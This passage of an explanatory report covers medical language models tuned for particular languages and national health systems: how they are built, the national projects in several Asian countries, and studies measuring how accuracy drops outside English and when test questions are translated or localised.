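# Language-specific medical language models: risks and assurance when a model is tuned for one country's health system

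## What is a language-specific medical language model, and who is building them?

A language-specific medical language model is a language model adapted to medicine in one language, usually for one country's health system. Language models are programs that produce text, and the best-known ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general models, built for all purposes and many languages. Researchers have tested the medical abilities of general models mostly on English-language medicine. Hospitals, companies and governments in several countries have therefore begun to make their own versions from local textbooks, patient records and clinical guidelines, which are official or professional recommendations on diagnosis and treatment. It is not obvious whether such a version is more reliable than a general model, or what its makers should have to show before doctors use it on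 patients, and both depend largely on how they made it.

### How builders train and adapt a model

A language model starts out as a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, usually billions of them. Its makers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Training minimises the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the whole text, which is small when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next token. Sugimoto (2026), in *医療LLMの現在地*, contrasts this with older methods, in which experts had to label the training data by hand, which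 limited the amount of data.

This first phase, pretraining, gives the model its grammar and most of its knowledge. It is very expensive, so most builders of medical models adapt an existing model, called the base model. They do this in four main ways, which they often combine.

Continual pretraining continues the same prediction task on a chosen set of documents. In *Building Effective Japanese Medical LLMs with an Open Recipe for Domain Adaptation*, Aizawa, Arase and colleagues (2026) trained Japanese base models on a medical corpus of 79.6 billion tokens, including Japanese clinical guidelines and medical textbooks. The method suits large amounts of new knowledge because the content ends up in the model's parameters, but it does little to teach the model how to answer a question.

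Builders do this by fine-tuning, which is training on example questions and answers. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that only the tokens of the answer count. *TurkishMedLLM* (2026) describes a Turkish model fine-tuned on 210,791 medical questions with answers. Its base model is Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with eight billion parameters. The developers left those parameters unchanged and added a correction to each large table of parameters W. The model then computes with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables, and only B and A change during training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B and A each 16 numbers wide, the correction needs about 131,000. Reductions like this lower the cost of fine-tuning enough for a university group or a single hospital to afford it.

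In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Multiple-choice exams are convenient for this because a program can check the chosen letter against the key. Free-text advice is harder to score because a doctor or a second model has to judge it, and the trained model will pick up whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes.

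Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. The system searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the question. In the Turkish project, the developers split 22,135 hospital articles into 206,166 overlapping passages of up to 1,000 characters. A separate model turned each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system creates an embedding for it, selects the passages whose embeddings point in the most similar direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, and instructs the model to answer only from those passages. A hospital that relies on retrieval can replace a guideline the day it changes, without retraining the model, and a doctor can look up the passage behind an answer. But the answer can be no better than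 the passages the search finds.

### What "local" includes

"Local" covers three things, each of which a model can get right or wrong independently. The first is language, including medical vocabulary, the abbreviations in hospital notes and the way patients describe pain. The second is medical content, meaning how diseases arise, present and respond to treatment. Most of this is the same everywhere, though the frequency of diseases varies between populations. The third is the health system, including its guidelines, licensed drugs, insurance rules and emergency numbers.

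Suppose a man in Osaka tells a model, in Japanese, that he has a crushing pain in his chest and left arm. The model replies in Japanese that this may be a heart attack and that he should call 911 at once. The language and the medical advice are correct, but the ambulance number in Japan is 119.

Most errors of this type are harder to spot. In *東京大学 松尾・岩澤研究室、医療現場のDXの実現を目指し日本語版医療特化型LLMを開発し、対話型AIサービスを公開*, a March 2026 release about its own medical model, the University of Tokyo suggests that users try a question about functional training (exercises that help people keep their everyday abilities) under Japan's long-term care insurance. The user asks which statement is correct, and the statements cover whether certified care workers carry out the training, whether it requires a doctor's instruction, and whether it includes practice in household tasks. A model could know a great deal about rehabilitation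 and still choose wrongly, because the answer depends on the insurance scheme's rules. The university reports that its model has knowledge of the national health system that existing models lack, but it supports this with an example question rather than a separate score for questions of that type.

A language-specific medical model must cover the language, medicine and the country's health system, but builders can also supply just one of these. *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image* (2026) lists BioBERT, a small model that was trained on biomedical papers from the American databases PubMed and PMC and does not cover Japanese. It also lists the Japanese versions of Meta's Llama models, which the company ELYZA made by fine-tuning on Japanese text, without special training in medicine.

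Examination scores, the results builders quote most often, are therefore harder to interpret. According to *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), the standard test for medical models in Japan is a set of multiple-choice questions from the physician licensing examinations. Such examinations combine all three components into a single percentage, so a model can score very well overall and still be weak on insurance rules or on who may prescribe what.

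### Who is building them

The projects range from government announcements to systems that doctors consult every day.

Singapore's project is among the newest to be made public. On 9 July 2026 the health minister, Ong Ye Kung, announced the Singapore Medical Foundation AI Model, or SIMFONI, which will adapt existing models with local clinical data and guidelines. Xinhua's *Singapore launches national AI medical model initiative using local clinical data* (2026) gives its first uses as decision support for diabetes, high blood pressure and high blood lipids in primary care, and the diagnosis and management of eye diseases. The plan is to connect the models to the national electronic medical records later. The Consortium for Clinical Research and Innovation, Singapore (CRIS), which runs the programme, set it up in 2025 and says it is still at an early stage. In *Singapore Medical Foundation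 AI Model (SIMFONI)*, CRIS says it wants to adapt the models to a multi-ethnic population, local disease patterns, clinical guidelines and care pathways (the order of services through which a health system sends a patient). It does not list language. Singapore's doctors work largely in English, so for them "local" mainly means the medical content and the health system.

South Korea's national model is also still a plan. On 6 August 2026 the government adopted a Basic AI Healthcare Strategy with 12 initiatives (MLex, *South Korea adopts AI healthcare strategy amid shift to super-aged society*, 2026). It intends to develop a "sovereign" medical AI from Korean medical data and the country's own AI models (Bae, *보건소부터 공공병원까지 AI로 연결…'한국형 소버린 의료AI'도 개발*, 2026). Other parts of the strategy are closer to use. Public health centres are to receive tools that help read X-rays and write up consultations,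 and in the second half of 2026 the city of Daegu was due to try out a platform for directing ambulances to suitable hospitals.

Japan has gone further in research. In 2024 NCGM, a national medical centre, ran a competition for medical language models under a government innovation programme. Both teams that applied won support, according to NCGM's *「統合型ヘルスケアシステムの構築における生成AIの活用」に係る公募の実施結果* (2024). One team belongs to the National Institute of Informatics, and the other is led by Sakura Internet, a cloud computing company working with the University of Tokyo and others.

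The institute's models are called SIP-jmed-llm. The version that Aizawa and colleagues presented in May 2026 is a mixture of experts, which means that only part of the network, here 22 billion parameters, processes each token. On benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method) that included the national medical examination, it performed about as well as 70-billion-parameter models whose makers have not disclosed how they built them. It is a tested research model that anyone can download.

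The second team has produced several models. To build the one released in March 2026, the University of Tokyo enlarged a Chinese base model, Qwen-2.5-72B, to 109 billion parameters, continued its pretraining on medical papers and other medical texts, and then trained it to follow instructions. The model answered 93.3% of the 2025 licensing questions correctly. With retrieval and a majority vote over several answers, the figure rose to about 98%, excluding questions that need a picture or a calculation. The university offered the model to researchers through a chat service until 31 August 2026 and ruled out its use in diagnosis or treatment.

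A larger consortium of ten institutions followed in May with models for hospital paperwork, described in Sakura Internet's *医療現場の事務作業を支援する高性能な日本語LLMを開発しました* (2026). It tested them on tasks such as drafting discharge summaries, converting the names of laboratory tests into standard codes and filling in a stroke register from case data. The best result on the stroke register was 92.2% accuracy, compared with 94 to 95% for people doing the same work. The University of Tokyo published five of the models in July, and its *東京大学 松尾・岩澤研究室、医療業務支援向け日本語LLMおよび安全性検証ツール群を公開* (2026) repeats that they assist with office work and do not diagnose or treat patients. The consortium plans to introduce the technology into hospitals in stages.

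The Turkish model is a much smaller project, and its developers have so far tested it on questions rather than patients. They compared five set-ups, with and without fine-tuning, retrieval and a safety prompt, and relied heavily on automated scoring. They intend it for patient education and clinician-supervised applications. Their material is question-and-answer datasets and hospital articles in Turkish, which cover the language and general medical content far more directly than Turkish guidelines or insurance. Brazilian researchers have trained a model on their country's clinical guidelines.

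Seoul National University Hospital's model, KMed.ai, is somewhere between testing and routine use. The hospital unveiled it on 28 November 2025 with Naver, South Korea's largest internet company. According to DigitalToday, the training material includes Korean medical law, guidelines from various departments, and a set of clinical questions and answers from the hospital. The hospital had released the model by March 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Sharing Leading Models in Public Healthcare AI* reports that it summarises patient records and makes recommendations that take health insurance criteria into account. Although these tasks involve the workings of the health system, the published results are examination scores of 96.4 points at the launch and 98 later. Seoul National University's *How AI Is Transforming Medicine at SNUH* (2026) reports that the hospital has also released a separate open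 model for clinical reasoning, hari-q2.5-thinking, which scored 89% on a mock licensing examination, and that it plans 17 variants for different specialties.

Chinese hospitals already use their own models on a large scale. Doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai led the development of Med-Go, which retrieves a patient's history during the consultation and offers suggestions in complicated cases. According to the hospital team and local government, it has reached 46 community health centres in the Pudong district and more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere in the country (China Daily, *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals*, 2026). West China Hospital in Chengdu's system, Huaxi Hongyi, combines more than 10 general models with over 50 specialised ones. The hospital says its documentation tool produced more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025. These figures show that the systems are in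 use, but not how often the suggestions or records are correct.

### The reasons builders give

The reason most often given for building these models is that existing ones fit local conditions poorly. The Singapore consortium argues that most models used in healthcare were trained on data about Western populations, which makes them less accurate and less relevant in Singapore. The Turkish developers worry about answers that are mistranslated, unsupported or not adapted to Turkey. *Asia's healthcare AI moves from trials to real-world deployment* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that speakers from Taiwan and China at a September 2026 forum in Wonju, South Korea, also argued that models should fit local patients, languages and guidelines.

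Privacy is a separate argument for these models, and it would apply even if general models were perfectly accurate. Sakura Internet points out that many ordinary AI services process patient information on foreign servers or under an outside company's control, which makes it hard for hospitals to track. The consortium aimed to build a medical model nearly as good as the best commercial ones that hospitals could use without any patient data leaving the building, according to a project summary from ABCI, a Japanese computing facility it used.

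To achieve that, a hospital has to run the model on its own machines or on a cloud it controls. Asan Medical Center (2026), a large hospital in Seoul, already has a retrieval system on a closed network, where staff can look up sepsis protocols and antibiotic guidelines within seconds. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) concerns a similar aim at a Japanese university hospital, which is to run agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps, on the hospital's own hardware. The hardware needed depends heavily on the model's size. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the eight billion parameters of the Turkish model's base need about 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single graphics card. The largest of the Japanese consortium's models has 355 billion parameters and would need about 710 gigabytes.

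The last reason is national independence. Seoul National University presents KMed.ai as a deliberate step away from dependence on foreign AI platforms, and the hospital's director has called medical AI a national strategic technology. The explainer *What is AI Basic Healthcare?* goes further, treating a Korean medical model as essential to the stable operation of the health system. In Japan, Aizawa and Kobayashi object in *日本の医療を支える国産オープン大規模言語モデルの研究開発* that large foreign companies lead the field and tend to keep their methods secret. They want an open model based on Japan's language, culture and institutions that other researchers and companies can build on.

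Builders differ in how much independence they seek. Four of the five models that the University of Tokyo published in July 2026 are built on foreign base models, and the fifth is a small research model that the university trained from scratch. The National Institute of Informatics chose Japanese base models with disclosed training data and also documented its medical corpus, reasoning that people need to know what a medical model learned from.

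## How much do models lose when medicine is not in English?

Builders of local models often argue that existing models fit their country poorly. Researchers can test the language part of that argument by asking a model the same medical question in two languages. The medicine and the health system stay the same, so any difference in the answers comes from the language or the translation. The losses reported so far range from nothing to about three quarters of a model's score.

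### The HealMed results

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most carefully checked comparison. It took 1,000 English items from nine existing medical datasets and machine-translated them into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two medical experts fluent in both languages then reviewed every translation and corrected it where necessary. In each language, 300 items are multiple-choice questions, mostly from professional examinations. Another 300 are inference tasks, in which the model reads two statements, such as a line from a patient's history and a claim about that patient, and decides whether the second follows from or contradicts the first. The other 400 ask for a written answer.

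Fourteen models completed the multiple-choice and inference tasks, and ten of them also wrote free-text answers. Scores were higher in English than in every other language, but the size of the gap varied widely.

| Language | Mean loss in accuracy against English (percentage points) | Mean loss in free-text score (scale of 1 to 5) | Free-text answers scoring below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 10.3% |
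| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 | 0.09 to 0.27 | 17.4% |
| Japanese, Chinese | 6.1 and 6.5 | 0.09 to 0.27 | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 | 0.36 | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 | 0.94 | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 | 1.26 | 59.7% |

(The free-text figures in the second and third rows cover all five languages together.)

HealMed groups Thai with Swahili and Zulu as a lower-resource language, meaning one with relatively little digital text and few labelled datasets. Surprisingly, the models lost about as much accuracy in Thai as in Japanese or Chinese. Small losses by a single model in European languages need some caution, because each examination dataset has only 75 questions per language, so one question changes a model's score on that dataset by 1.3 points.

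The averages also hide large differences between models. HealMed compares each model's mean accuracy in the three lower-resource languages with its mean in the six others. The gap was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for the five proprietary models, whose makers do not release the parameters, and 13.6 to 20.8 points for the three medically specialised models. It varied widely among general models that anyone can download. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65%, but gaps of 26.8 and 9.7 points.

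These gaps understate the loss in Zulu, because Thai raises the lower-resource average. In the full results, the five proprietary models scored 6 to 13 points lower in Zulu than in English, and each of the other nine scored at least 20 points lower. Qwen2.5-72B, which the University of Tokyo enlarged and retrained for Japanese medicine, scored 77% in English, 71% in Japanese and 26% in Zulu.

Medical training did not fix this and may have made it worse. Google made MedGemma-27B by training its general model Gemma 3 further on medical text, and HealMed includes both models at the same size. In English, MedGemma averaged 76.9% against Gemma's 70.8%. The two scored about the same in Swahili, but in Zulu MedGemma scored lower, with 41.0% against 49.8%. A hospital that chose between them on English scores would pick the weaker model for its Zulu-speaking patients.

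Some of the worst Zulu scores probably have little to do with medical knowledge. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, answered 1.3% of one set of Spanish examination questions correctly in Zulu, while choosing at random among five options would give about 20%. The instructions asked for a single capital letter and nothing else, and the model most likely scored so low because it often failed to return one. Failing to follow the answer format is still a fault in a system meant for patients, but a developer could fix it more easily than missing knowledge.

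The proprietary and specialised models also differ in age and size, which may explain part of the gap between them. The specialised models date from December 2024 to May 2025, and one has only 3.8 billion parameters, while three of the proprietary models came out in 2026. Age cannot explain all of the gap, since OpenAI's o4-mini came out a month before MedGemma and was among the five stable models. Whatever the reason, hospitals that keep patient data in-house need a downloadable model, and in HealMed the downloadable models lost most outside English.

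These results concern only language. A Zulu item in HealMed is a question translated from, say, an American or Spanish examination, so a high score is not evidence that a model knows South African guidelines.

### What goes wrong in written answers

GPT-5.5 scored each free-text answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with a reference answer, agreement with medical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety, and the overall score was the mean of the five. Neither of the two proprietary models scored lower in the lower-resource languages. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource group and 4.35 in the lower, and Gemini-3-Flash averaged 3.93 in both. Scores fell for all eight downloadable models, by 0.50 to 1.38 points for the medically specialised ones.

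The most common fault was terminology, such as a wrong or non-standard name for a disease, drug or part of the body. It affected 64% of Zulu answers and 50% of Swahili answers. Poor grammar or wording obscured the medical meaning in 53% of Zulu answers and 40% of Swahili answers. The model replied in the wrong language, or mixed languages in a way that made the answer hard to follow, in 31% of Zulu answers and 17% of Swahili answers. The grader accepted ordinary borrowings such as "MRI", which doctors in many countries use untranslated.

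Low safety scores were less common, at 22.5% in Zulu and 16.6% in Swahili, so many of the faulty answers were garbled but not obviously dangerous. They could still cause harm if the garbled part is the instruction to go to hospital.

A model can evidently work on a problem in one language and answer in another. The HealMed team looked at 15 answers in each of Japanese, Chinese and Thai from HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. For all 15 Chinese answers, the reasoning was mainly in Chinese. Only seven of the Thai answers came with any reasoning, and in all seven it was mainly in English, even where the final answer was in Thai. A model like this may find the right medical content and then lose some of it when it writes the answer in the patient's language.

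The reliability of the free-text scores depends on the grader, GPT-5.5. Medical experts rescored 45 answers in each of Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Their overall average was almost identical to GPT-5.5's in Thai, but 0.76 points higher in Japanese. That gap is almost as large as the entire loss reported for Swahili, and *HealMed* contains no such check for Swahili or Zulu. The size of the free-text losses in those two languages is therefore uncertain. The evidence that scores fall is stronger, because multiple-choice scores also fall and don't depend on a grader.

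### Why other studies find smaller gaps, or none

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a wider but less closely checked comparison of 56 models in 12 languages. It used GlobMed, the collection from which HealMed took most of its machine translations. Nearly every model did clearly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. On datasets originally written in English, models scored significantly lower in most other languages than in English, but the differences among the major languages were notably smaller when the datasets were originally written in Spanish and scores were compared with Spanish. Part of the English advantage therefore seems to arise because the other versions are translations, a problem that also affects training data.

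Translation is not the only cause of lower scores in other languages. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) uses questions from Spanish health examinations, so the English version is the translation. Models still scored higher in English, except Llama-3.1-70B, which did equally well in both.

Yang and colleagues also tried 30 samples from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, in six languages and again found disparities. Thirty samples are too few to establish the size of a gap. Free-text scores are also comparable across languages only if the same grader produced them and is equally reliable in each, which the Japanese result in HealMed gives reason to doubt. Results were more encouraging for the small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) that the team trained on GlobMed itself. They improved by nearly 40% on average and more than threefold at best in low-resource languages. The training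 and test material came from the same family of datasets, which may exaggerate the gain, but part of the loss seems correctable.

Some studies found almost no difference between languages. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 public chatbots 150 yes-or-no questions in May 2025, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary infections. The chatbots answered 95.3% correctly in English and 93.8% in Chinese. The test had limited ability to detect a gap, because both scores were close to the maximum and random guessing would score 50%.

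Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, did find a loss in some languages on a similarly simple task. Seven models judged 1,975 health claims about foods and nutrients, machine-translated into 21 languages. Accuracy was about 97% in English, slightly higher in Portuguese, about 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. British or European regulators had authorised every claim in this part of the study, so "supported" was always the correct answer. A model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%, so the lower scores may reflect a weaker tendency to agree in some languages as much as less knowledge.

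The largest study to find roughly equal performance across languages tested the diagnosis of rare diseases. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) converted 4,917 published cases into prompts in ten languages and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. GPT-4o put the correct disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in the other nine languages. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, performed worse overall but was similarly consistent across languages.

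The design removed most of the ways language could hurt performance. A template built each prompt from the patient's age, sex and a list of symptoms in standard terms, which experts had already translated. The models did not have to interpret a doctor's narrative or a patient's own description, and they were instructed to name the diseases in English. In a check on 100 cases in German, Italian and Spanish, answering in the local language made no consistent difference. The models still had to work out the disease from the symptoms, but they could do this with knowledge learned mainly from English text. But in Japanese, the lowest-scoring language, GPT-4o returned no usable diagnosis in 247 cases, compared with one in English. The published percentages leave those cases out.

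When doctors scored fuller reasoning, the advantage of English depended heavily on the model. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), two physicians used an 18-point scale to compare English and French answers to 180 cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.08 points higher in English, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The gap was 0.37 points for DeepSeek-R1, 0.49 for the older GPT-4-Turbo, 0.78 for the small medical model BioMistral-7B and 0.91, still only 5% of the scale, for Llama-405B.

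The gaps were larger in Polish. Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave six models 30 unpublished cases, most or all of them based on real patients. For each case, the model had to propose three diagnoses, argue for and against each, choose further tests, give a final diagnosis and say whether the patient needed to be admitted to hospital. Physicians scored the answers out of 24.

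GPT-5 averaged 19.2 in both Polish and English, though with only 30 cases the true difference could be up to two points either way. Four downloadable models, two of them medical, scored 2.8 to 6.7 points higher in English. Most of the difference was in reasoning and the choice of tests. Qwen2.5 had the largest gap, but it reached the right final diagnosis in 75% of Polish cases and 80% of English ones, so a test that recorded only the final diagnosis would have missed most of its decline.

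Bielik, a Polish-specific model, also showed no detectable gap, but it scored only 11.4 in English and 11.1 in Polish. Llama 3.3 lost five points in Polish and still averaged 12.0. Bielik is far smaller than the Llama model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of Polish training. But a small language gap is a poor reason to choose a model that scores low in both languages.

The gap can also vary by task within a single study. In *Beyond English Benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) built a test called ClinicalBr from 2,892 case reports in Brazilian medical journals, each in Portuguese and English. When four models had to name the diagnosis from the presentation and test results, all did better in English, by 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points. OpenAI's o3-mini, the most accurate, reached 63.9% in English and 55.8% in Portuguese. Sabiá-4, which the Brazilian company Maritaca AI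 trained for Portuguese, scored 10.7 points lower in Portuguese than in English. When the models were given the diagnosis and had to plan the treatment, their accuracy scores in the two languages differed by no more than half a percentage point.

Souza and colleagues conclude that English helps a model retrieve a single fact but matters much less when the model reasons. This conclusion fits the larger losses of the two models without a strong reasoning method, but it fits the Polish results poorly, because reasoning suffered more than the final diagnosis there.

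The grading may also explain part of the gap. One language model judged whether each ClinicalBr diagnosis was right or wrong, while three scored the treatment plans for accuracy, completeness and clarity. One of those three gave Portuguese plans higher scores, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers combined the scores from all three. They did not check the diagnoses this way. A difference of 7 to 12 points over 2,135 cases is unlikely to come entirely from the choice of grader, but its exact size may depend on that choice. The results for recommending tests are weak evidence because every score was very low and the paper's table and text disagree about which language did better.

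On ClinicalBr's 219 cases of tropical and endemic disease, including Chagas disease, leprosy and dengue, every model named the diagnosis at least as well as it did on the full set, in both languages. This weakens a common argument for local models, that general ones will not recognise local diseases. These diseases have a large international literature, so a model can learn about them without any Brazilian text, but it can hardly learn a Brazilian referral rule that way.

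Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in the tasks they set. Models lose little when they only have to recognise standard symptom terms in the second language. Reading a full case, weighing several diagnoses and writing clear advice each add a step where a weak command of the language can cause an error. The generation of the model matters too, as o3 and GPT-5 lost almost nothing in tasks where older or smaller models lost a good deal. But newer models do not always lose less. o3-mini, from 2025, lost eight points in Portuguese, whereas GPT-4o, from 2024, performed nearly equally across ten languages on the rare-disease lists. A builder cannot infer the loss for one language and task from a study of another.

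### Errors that differ in kind

A model that scores equally well in two languages may still pose different risks in each. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four public chatbots in English and Traditional Chinese on 25 questions about life after cancer, taken from local patient organisations and online communities. Five clinicians rated how useful the answers were and decided together whether each was safe. They rated all four chatbots slightly more useful in Chinese, and judged 8 of the 100 Chinese answers unsafe, compared with 12 of the 100 English ones.

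Four of the unsafe English answers, but none of the Chinese ones, directed the user to unsuitable services, such as support organisations or workplace schemes that do not operate in Hong Kong. Two of the unsafe Chinese answers recommended unproven additional therapies such as supplements, which none of the unsafe English answers did. These numbers are small. In both languages, most unsafe answers were unsafe because the chatbot interpreted a symptom or test result too confidently, or gave treatment advice that only a doctor should give. In English, one chatbot interpreted changing levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, as reassuring. In Chinese, the advice more often concerned long-term treatment, such as whether to continue an antiviral drug.

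The chatbots' safety ranking changed with the language. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no unsafe answers in English but five in Chinese, the most of the four chatbots. HK Chat, a Hong Kong product, gave six in English and one in Chinese. Each chatbot answered each question only once, so the exact order may be partly due to chance. The classification of answers looks sound, since an independent assessor agreed with the panel on 248 of 250 answers, including those from a second round with an improved prompt.

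The models probably suggested the wrong services because they use language as a clue to location. Most English text about cancer support concerns other countries, and an English question gives little sign that the person asking lives in Hong Kong. Access to web search did not prevent these errors. After studying the errors, the clinicians wrote an improved prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro that set out the local context and limited the chatbot to providing information. With this prompt, the two unsafe English answers became safe and usefulness rose in both languages. The improvement may be smaller on new questions, because the clinicians based the prompt on errors from the same 25 questions they tested it on.

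### Minority languages within a country

A national model is usually tuned for the country's main medical language, which some patients do not speak well. None of the studies above tested models with such patients. The Swahili and Zulu results, the closest evidence, suggest that the loss can be several times larger than the gap between English and another major language.

A national average can easily hide a large loss of accuracy in a minority language. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly in the language of 90% of patients, and 60% in the language of the other 10%, its overall accuracy is 82.5%. That looks like a minor decline from 85%, but patients in the smaller group receive wrong answers 40% of the time instead of 15%.

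The risk also depends on who uses the system. If a doctor consults it in the main language and speaks to the patient through an interpreter, the model does not process the minority language, although the interpreter may still make mistakes. A chatbot for patients, or a program that writes notes from a recorded consultation, has to process the minority language directly, so it is subject to the full loss in performance. The doctor may be unable to read, and therefore correct, what the chatbot told the patient.

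An obvious remedy is to translate automatically into the model's stronger language. Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues suggest studying this for models that do much better in English, but warn that it brings translation errors, delay and further privacy problems. It also requires a translation system that works well in the minority language, and such a system is least likely to exist for the languages in which the medical model is weakest.

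Singapore will face this question with its national project, because Malay, Mandarin and Tamil are official languages there alongside English. The GlobMed dataset includes Malay as a low-resource language but omits Tamil, and Yang and colleagues did not benchmark models in either language. If patients are ever to use Singapore's models directly, the developers will have to measure performance in Malay and Tamil themselves.

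## What changes when training data or tests are translated?

Having a language model translate an English test is the quickest way to get a Malay or Tamil test for medical language models, and many developers get their training data the same way. Some systems also translate during use, turning a patient's question into English and the answer back into the patient's language. A translation mistake in a test distorts the score, so a hospital may choose the wrong model. If the mistake is in training data, the model may learn it and repeat it to many patients. A mistake in a live conversation affects one patient immediately and may go unnoticed.

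### Translated test questions

*HealMed* kept its original machine translations, so it could test the same models on both the machine-translated questions and the versions that medical experts had corrected. The experts rated the machine translations highly, with averages of 4.72 for accuracy, 4.71 for fluency and 4.88 for completeness on a scale of 1 to 5. They changed 4.8% of the words on average, but only 1.8% in Swahili and 1.1% in Zulu.

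Accuracy on the multiple-choice and inference tasks still changed after the correction, by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. These changes were larger than in any of the other five languages. Some scores rose and others fell.

Some of this change may be due to chance. The averages use the size of each shift regardless of direction, so they also include ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. The team subtracted the change in English, where both versions had the same source text, which removes general drift but not the random variation in each score. The smaller shifts in German or Spanish suggest that chance does not explain all of the change.

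The shifts matter more when the language gap is small. The 28.9-point loss in Zulu is five times the average shift, so translation errors cannot account for it. The 5.9-point loss in Thai is only one point larger than the shift. With uncorrected questions, a model's loss in Thai could have been close to zero or nearly twice as large.

The pattern was more consistent for free-text questions. Scores were lower on the corrected version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, though usually by only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. *HealMed* suggests that the language model grading the answers may have been closer to the literal wording of the machine translations. If so, a machine-translated test gives models slightly higher scores than one phrased as local people would phrase it.

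It is also unclear what counts as a correct medical translation. A Japanese clinician on the project preferred most terms in Japanese but kept English for scans and laboratory tests. A Thai clinician kept far more English, because many technical terms have no authoritative Thai version. An expert who changes a Thai word back into English may therefore be following local usage rather than correcting an error. Very few clinicians gave these views, but they suggest that a translation program should not translate as many terms as possible.

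Many developers check their translations less thoroughly. *ArogyaSutra* (2026), a project on medical reasoning in Indian languages, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate test questions into seven languages. The developers then translated the questions back into English and used embeddings to compare their meaning with the originals, finding a similarity of about 0.93 to 0.94 out of 1. Medical practitioners reviewed a fifth of the translated questions and rated them 4.27 out of 5 on average, lower than the ratings in *HealMed*.

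Translating back into English can miss a poor translation, because a stilted word-for-word version often returns to English perfectly. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) raises the possibility that, for languages with little digital text, a high similarity score reflects English words the translator left in place.

*PersianMedQA* (2025) translates its questions from Persian into English, so translation errors lower the English scores and make the gap between English and Persian performance look smaller than it is. A medical expert compared English translations by Google Translate and two language models before the developers chose one of the language models.

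### A test rewritten for Japan

Correcting the wording does not help when a test is based on another country's health system. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in Japan. It started from OpenAI's HealthBench, in which doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a free-text answer, with points added for useful content and subtracted for harmful content. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. An answer that earns 15 of 20 positive points but loses 5 for harmful content scores (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5.

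GPT-5.5 first translated the conversations and rubrics into Japanese, which gave the researchers a translation-only version for comparison. It then used web search to draft a localised version, rewritten to fit the Japanese health system as well as the language. The model had to cite Japanese sources and leave the rubric points unchanged.

For each criterion in a case, a specialist doctor chose the translation or the draft, rewrote the criterion, or deleted it. The specialists accepted the draft for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Two other doctors then reviewed each case without knowing the source of any wording, and a group centred on the doctors among the authors settled the remaining objections. The final test has 79 consultations and 1,022 criteria, compared with 1,030 in the translation. The doctors' work was budgeted at about 80 hours and cost roughly 860,000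 yen, or 11,000 yen per case, so a national project could easily afford to localise a test of this size.

Many changes were substitutions, such as replacing American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones and American helplines with a Japanese support service. But changing a name is not always enough. In a case about cough syrup, which the team used to brief the doctors, inserting the name of a Japanese product would have penalised a true statement about its ingredients, because the Japanese formula is different. The reviewers also found five criteria that looked Japanese but still contained a foreign assumption, which a reviewer looking only for foreign names would miss. In one, the draft had swapped in the name of an institution, but the service it supposedly offers does not exist in Japan.

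Eighteen models then answered each consultation three times. In 44 of the 79 cases the conversation was identical in both versions, so the researchers could grade the same answers under both rubrics. Different verdicts could then come only from the rubric or from inconsistency in the grader. The researchers measured this inconsistency on 183 criteria that were the same in both versions, where regrading changed 7.3% of the verdicts. Among criteria with modified text, 17.7% of the verdicts changed. The rate was 10.7% where the draft had only rephrased the translation and 25.5% where it had adapted the content to Japan, so most of the effect comes from the health system rather than the wording.

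In one example, a consultation originally in Brazilian Portuguese, the user described acute chest pain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 replied in Japanese, telling the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive. It also mentioned #7119, a Japanese advice line for urgent medical problems. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the localised one, though only 4 of the 25 verdicts had changed.

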